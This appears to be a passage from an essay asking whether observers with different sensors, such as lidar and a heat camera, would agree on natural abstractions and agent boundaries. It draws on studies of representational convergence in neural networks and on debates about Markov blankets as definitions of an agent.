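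If Alice built a heat camera, she and Bob would share an observable, and if she also learned to predict it as he does, they would meet more of the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes an agreement that instruments would first have to bring about, so it doesn't replace the argument from instruments.

Whether a latent is natural also depends on which observables we compare. Wentworth and Lorell use the colour of a bike as an example of redundancy, because any small patch in a photograph of the bike reveals it. The colour of the dog's coat is not redundant between a lidar and a heat camera, because the two sensors don't both reveal it. Alice and Bob must agree on how to split up their observations before they can ask which latents are natural.

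The theorem might also apply to a dog's goal. Suppose a dog heads for the same lamp post throughout a walk, and let *X₁* be the first half of the walk and *X₂* the second. Observers could infer the goal from either half, and it might explain most of what the two halves share. But the two halves of a windblown plastic bag's journey also share a latent, the direction of the wind. Observers could agree on both latents and still not know that only the dog's goal belongs to an agent.

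### Convergence among AI models

Wentworth and Lorell cite neural networks as evidence that convergence happens in practice. A network turns each picture or sentence into a list of numbers, called a *representation*, and things it treats as alike get similar lists. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as networks improve, their representations converge on a single model of reality, even if one network was trained only on pictures and another only on text. They called this the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

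They tested this with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision model placed nearest to it. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then calculated the fraction of the ten that matched. The score would be 1 if both models always chose the same neighbours.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far larger collections. The alignment score between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still well above chance but close to no overlap. Models trained on the same kind of data stayed much more closely aligned with each other as the collection grew.

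A small collection forces agreement between models, because the nearest neighbour of a photographed car may be the only other car. In a large collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make in the language model. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, the score stayed stable. The models therefore agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. Comparisons of language models with sound and video models showed the same pattern. Koepke and colleagues describe the result as overlapping Umwelten.

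*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that Gröger and colleagues adjusted the scores by comparing them with scores for randomly paired inputs. After this adjustment, the trend towards a shared overall arrangement largely disappeared, but agreement about near neighbours survived. Koepke and colleagues object that ten neighbours out of 1,024 aren't very near, so the surviving agreement is only about broad categories.

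More capable language models seem to agree more with vision models, at least when the captions are good. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.66 between 21 language models' scores on a general knowledge test and their agreement with a vision model when people had written detailed captions. With short synthetic captions, the correlation was only 0.26, which could easily be chance. Even with good captions, the best pairs had an agreement score of a little over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models trained on the same kind of data.

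Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this convergence comes more from people than from the world. People took the photographs, usually of human surroundings, and named the categories that many of the models learned. The models also have similar designs. Bosch and colleagues conclude that current models share a human-centred Umwelt, and that systems converge where their senses, goals and other constraints overlap. They suggest that a bee with a bigger brain and more data would still not represent the world as a person does.

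They allow for some universal agreement. Echolocation, vision, touch and whiskers can all detect a solid object in the way. This fits the evidence from bats and electric fish, but it is agreement about bodies, not agents.

Their explanation is convincing for pictures and captions. A caption such as "a woman walking her dog" already separates the woman from the dog, so a language model that learns from captions never has to find the boundary. Koepke and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained only on 3D shapes aligned less well with other models unless researchers carefully selected part of their representations. A more informative test would be to train one model on lidar scans and another on sonar, both without human labels, and compare them.

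Some evidence comes from outside everyday human experience. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, while others take the positions of its atoms in space. The representations of these two kinds of model were more alike than those of vision and language models had been, and models that predicted energy more accurately had representations more like the best model's.

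Molecular data isn't collected for its human interest, so this counts against the idea that human-scale data explains all convergence. But the chemists who prepared the data had already divided the matter into atoms, so the models agreed only about how matter behaves given that division. The strings and the atomic positions also contained much of the same information. On structures unlike those in their training data, nearly all the models produced similar representations that contained little information, so systems can evidently agree because they have all missed the same things.

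### Whether being an agent depends on the observer

Soto thinks agency depends on the observer in the same way abstractions do. He adopts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, in which we treat something as having beliefs and goals because this helps us predict it. Observers with different sensors, goals or computing power will find the stance useful for predicting different things, so Soto expects them to count different things as agents. He adds that observers who have learned a great deal might still come to agree on what counts as an agent.

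One reply in the same discussion was that the stance must work for a reason. It helps predict what a dog will do, but not a plastic bag, because the two behave differently whether or not anyone makes predictions about them. This seems right, but an observer may lack the sensors to notice the difference.

Suppose a garden has a buried wire that sends a radio signal to a dog's collar, and the collar shocks the dog if it gets too close to the wire. A person who doesn't know about the wire sees a dog that walks to the middle of the lawn and turns back, apparently with no wish to leave. An observer that detects the radio signal sees a dog that keeps trying to get out and being stopped. Both pick out the same dog as an agent, but they disagree about its goal. The person could settle the disagreement with a radio receiver, but would first need a reason to suspect there was a signal.

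### Markov blankets

Some researchers have looked for a mathematical definition of an agent's boundary that doesn't depend on what an observer finds useful. Many of them use the *Markov blanket*, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* gives the example of a light that shines into someone's eyes, which then send signals to the brain. If the light affects the brain only through the eyes, then the eyes are a Markov blanket between the two, because anyone who knows exactly how the eyes responded can learn nothing more about the brain from the light.

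If a heater also warms the person's skin, an observer that can't sense heat leaves the heater and the skin out of its model, so the eyes are still a complete blanket in that model. An observer that can sense heat has to include the skin in the blanket too. The two observers draw different boundaries around the same person, and both are correct for the variables they have.

Sometimes an observer could discover that a variable is missing. If the light were hot, it would also affect the brain through the skin. The first observer would find that the light still helped predict the brain's state, even after accounting for the eyes. It would then have a reason to build an instrument to look for the missing route. A separate heater that goes on and off independently of the light would provide no such clue.

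Andrew Critch, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, distinguishes between influence that enters a system and influence that leaves it. He divides the world at each moment into four parts. The *viscera* are the inside of a living system. The *passive boundary* is the part of its boundary that the environment mainly controls, such as the eyes, and the *active boundary* is the part that the inside mainly controls, such as the muscles. Everything else is the *environment*. He then defines two kinds of leak:

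infiltration = what the environment now reveals about the next state of the viscera and active boundary, beyond what the viscera and the whole boundary now reveal

exfiltration = what the viscera now reveal about the next state of the environment and passive boundary, beyond what the environment and the whole boundary now reveal

If both are zero, the outside affects the inside only through the senses, and the inside affects the outside only through actions. Real organisms always leak a little. For example, a virus that slips into the body is a case of infiltration. Critch therefore asks only for an approximate blanket.

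A blanket alone doesn't make something an agent. *Understanding Agency Through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock has a fairly clear boundary that usually lasts longer than an animal's. Critch adds the condition that the viscera and boundary together make decisions that keep the arrangement going. A bacterium that repairs its membrane meets this condition. A rock doesn't, and neither does a thermostat, whose decisions preserve the temperature of a room and not the thermostat itself. Critch's definition is therefore narrower than one that includes anything that senses and acts to bring about an outcome, and he deliberately uses the term "living systems" instead of "agents".

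Critch believes that different parties could check such boundaries for themselves, because the definition relies only on information and causation. If so, observers with different sensors should converge on them. But his variables describe the complete state of the world, which no observer has access to. Applying his definition perfectly to the variables available to a bat and to those available to a lidar could still produce different boundaries.

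### Agents that move

Another problem is that agents move. In a model with a separate variable for every patch of a lawn at every second, the variables for the patches around a dog can serve as a blanket if the dog lies still. If it walks in a straight line at a known speed, the blanket can follow the same line. But if the dog turns left when somebody whistles and right otherwise, the patches on the left surround it in only some of the cases the model allows, and a blanket that covered both routes would include many patches where there is no dog.

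We can't wait to see which way the dog goes and then choose a Markov blanket, because the same blanket has to work for every possibility in the model. Sam Eisenstat devised this argument, and Demski (2023) published it in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. The argument is especially damaging because responding to events is a large part of what makes a dog an agent. We could avoid the problem by giving the model a single variable for the dog, wherever it is, but then we would have picked out the dog before using the blanket.

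Wentworth replied that this idea of a blanket is too narrow, because the variables don't have to belong to fixed places. "The temperature of the dog's skin" is a valid variable, even though its value comes from different patches of the lawn at different times. Demski agreed that the argument had wrongly assumed a blanket must fit neatly into an underlying causal model, and added a note to the post saying so.

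The retraction was only partial. Wentworth conceded that the simplest version of the idea doesn't specify where the agent is. Demski added that a blanket built from variables detached from the causal model may lose useful properties. For example, Critch's active and passive boundaries have to be causes and effects, and it isn't clear that such variables can be either. One commenter suggested linking a detailed causal model to a coarser one, so that every intervention in the detailed model corresponds to one in the coarser model. Another pointed out that blankets can change over time, but also that every variable has a blanket, so we can't identify objects from blankets alone.

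Wentworth's reply shows that a moving dog can have a Markov blanket, but not how an observer would find one. To measure the temperature of the dog's skin from one second to the next, a heat camera has to track the skin, so it must already pick out the dog. A sensor that loses track whenever the dog goes behind a bush can't supply this variable. Markov blankets are therefore more useful for testing a proposed boundary than for discovering one, and two observers could run the same test but start from different proposals.

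### No single boundary

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues, makes a more general criticism. It responds to the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who uses Markov blankets to describe what separates a living thing from its surroundings. The paper argues that the mathematics doesn't provide a single principled boundary between an agent and its environment without added assumptions, including a choice of which variables to model.

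One published reply accepts this but denies that it is a problem. It argues that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that the extra assumptions needn't be arbitrary. Biology gives good reasons to agree. A cell in an ant's leg, the ant and its colony each have a boundary of some kind, and a biologist may need any of the three. Living boundaries also change, because organisms continually break down and rebuild the membranes and skin that enclose them.

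If there are many legitimate boundaries, we can't expect every observer to draw the same one, but we can ask whether observers with the same question would. The blind woman and her guide dog may count as one agent if we ask whether they will cross the road, but they count as two if we ask how much food they need. An observer with a lidar and another with a heat camera could agree in both cases. But neither sensor would detect the woman saying "forward", so both observers might think the dog decided to set off, while an observer with a microphone would trace the decision to her.
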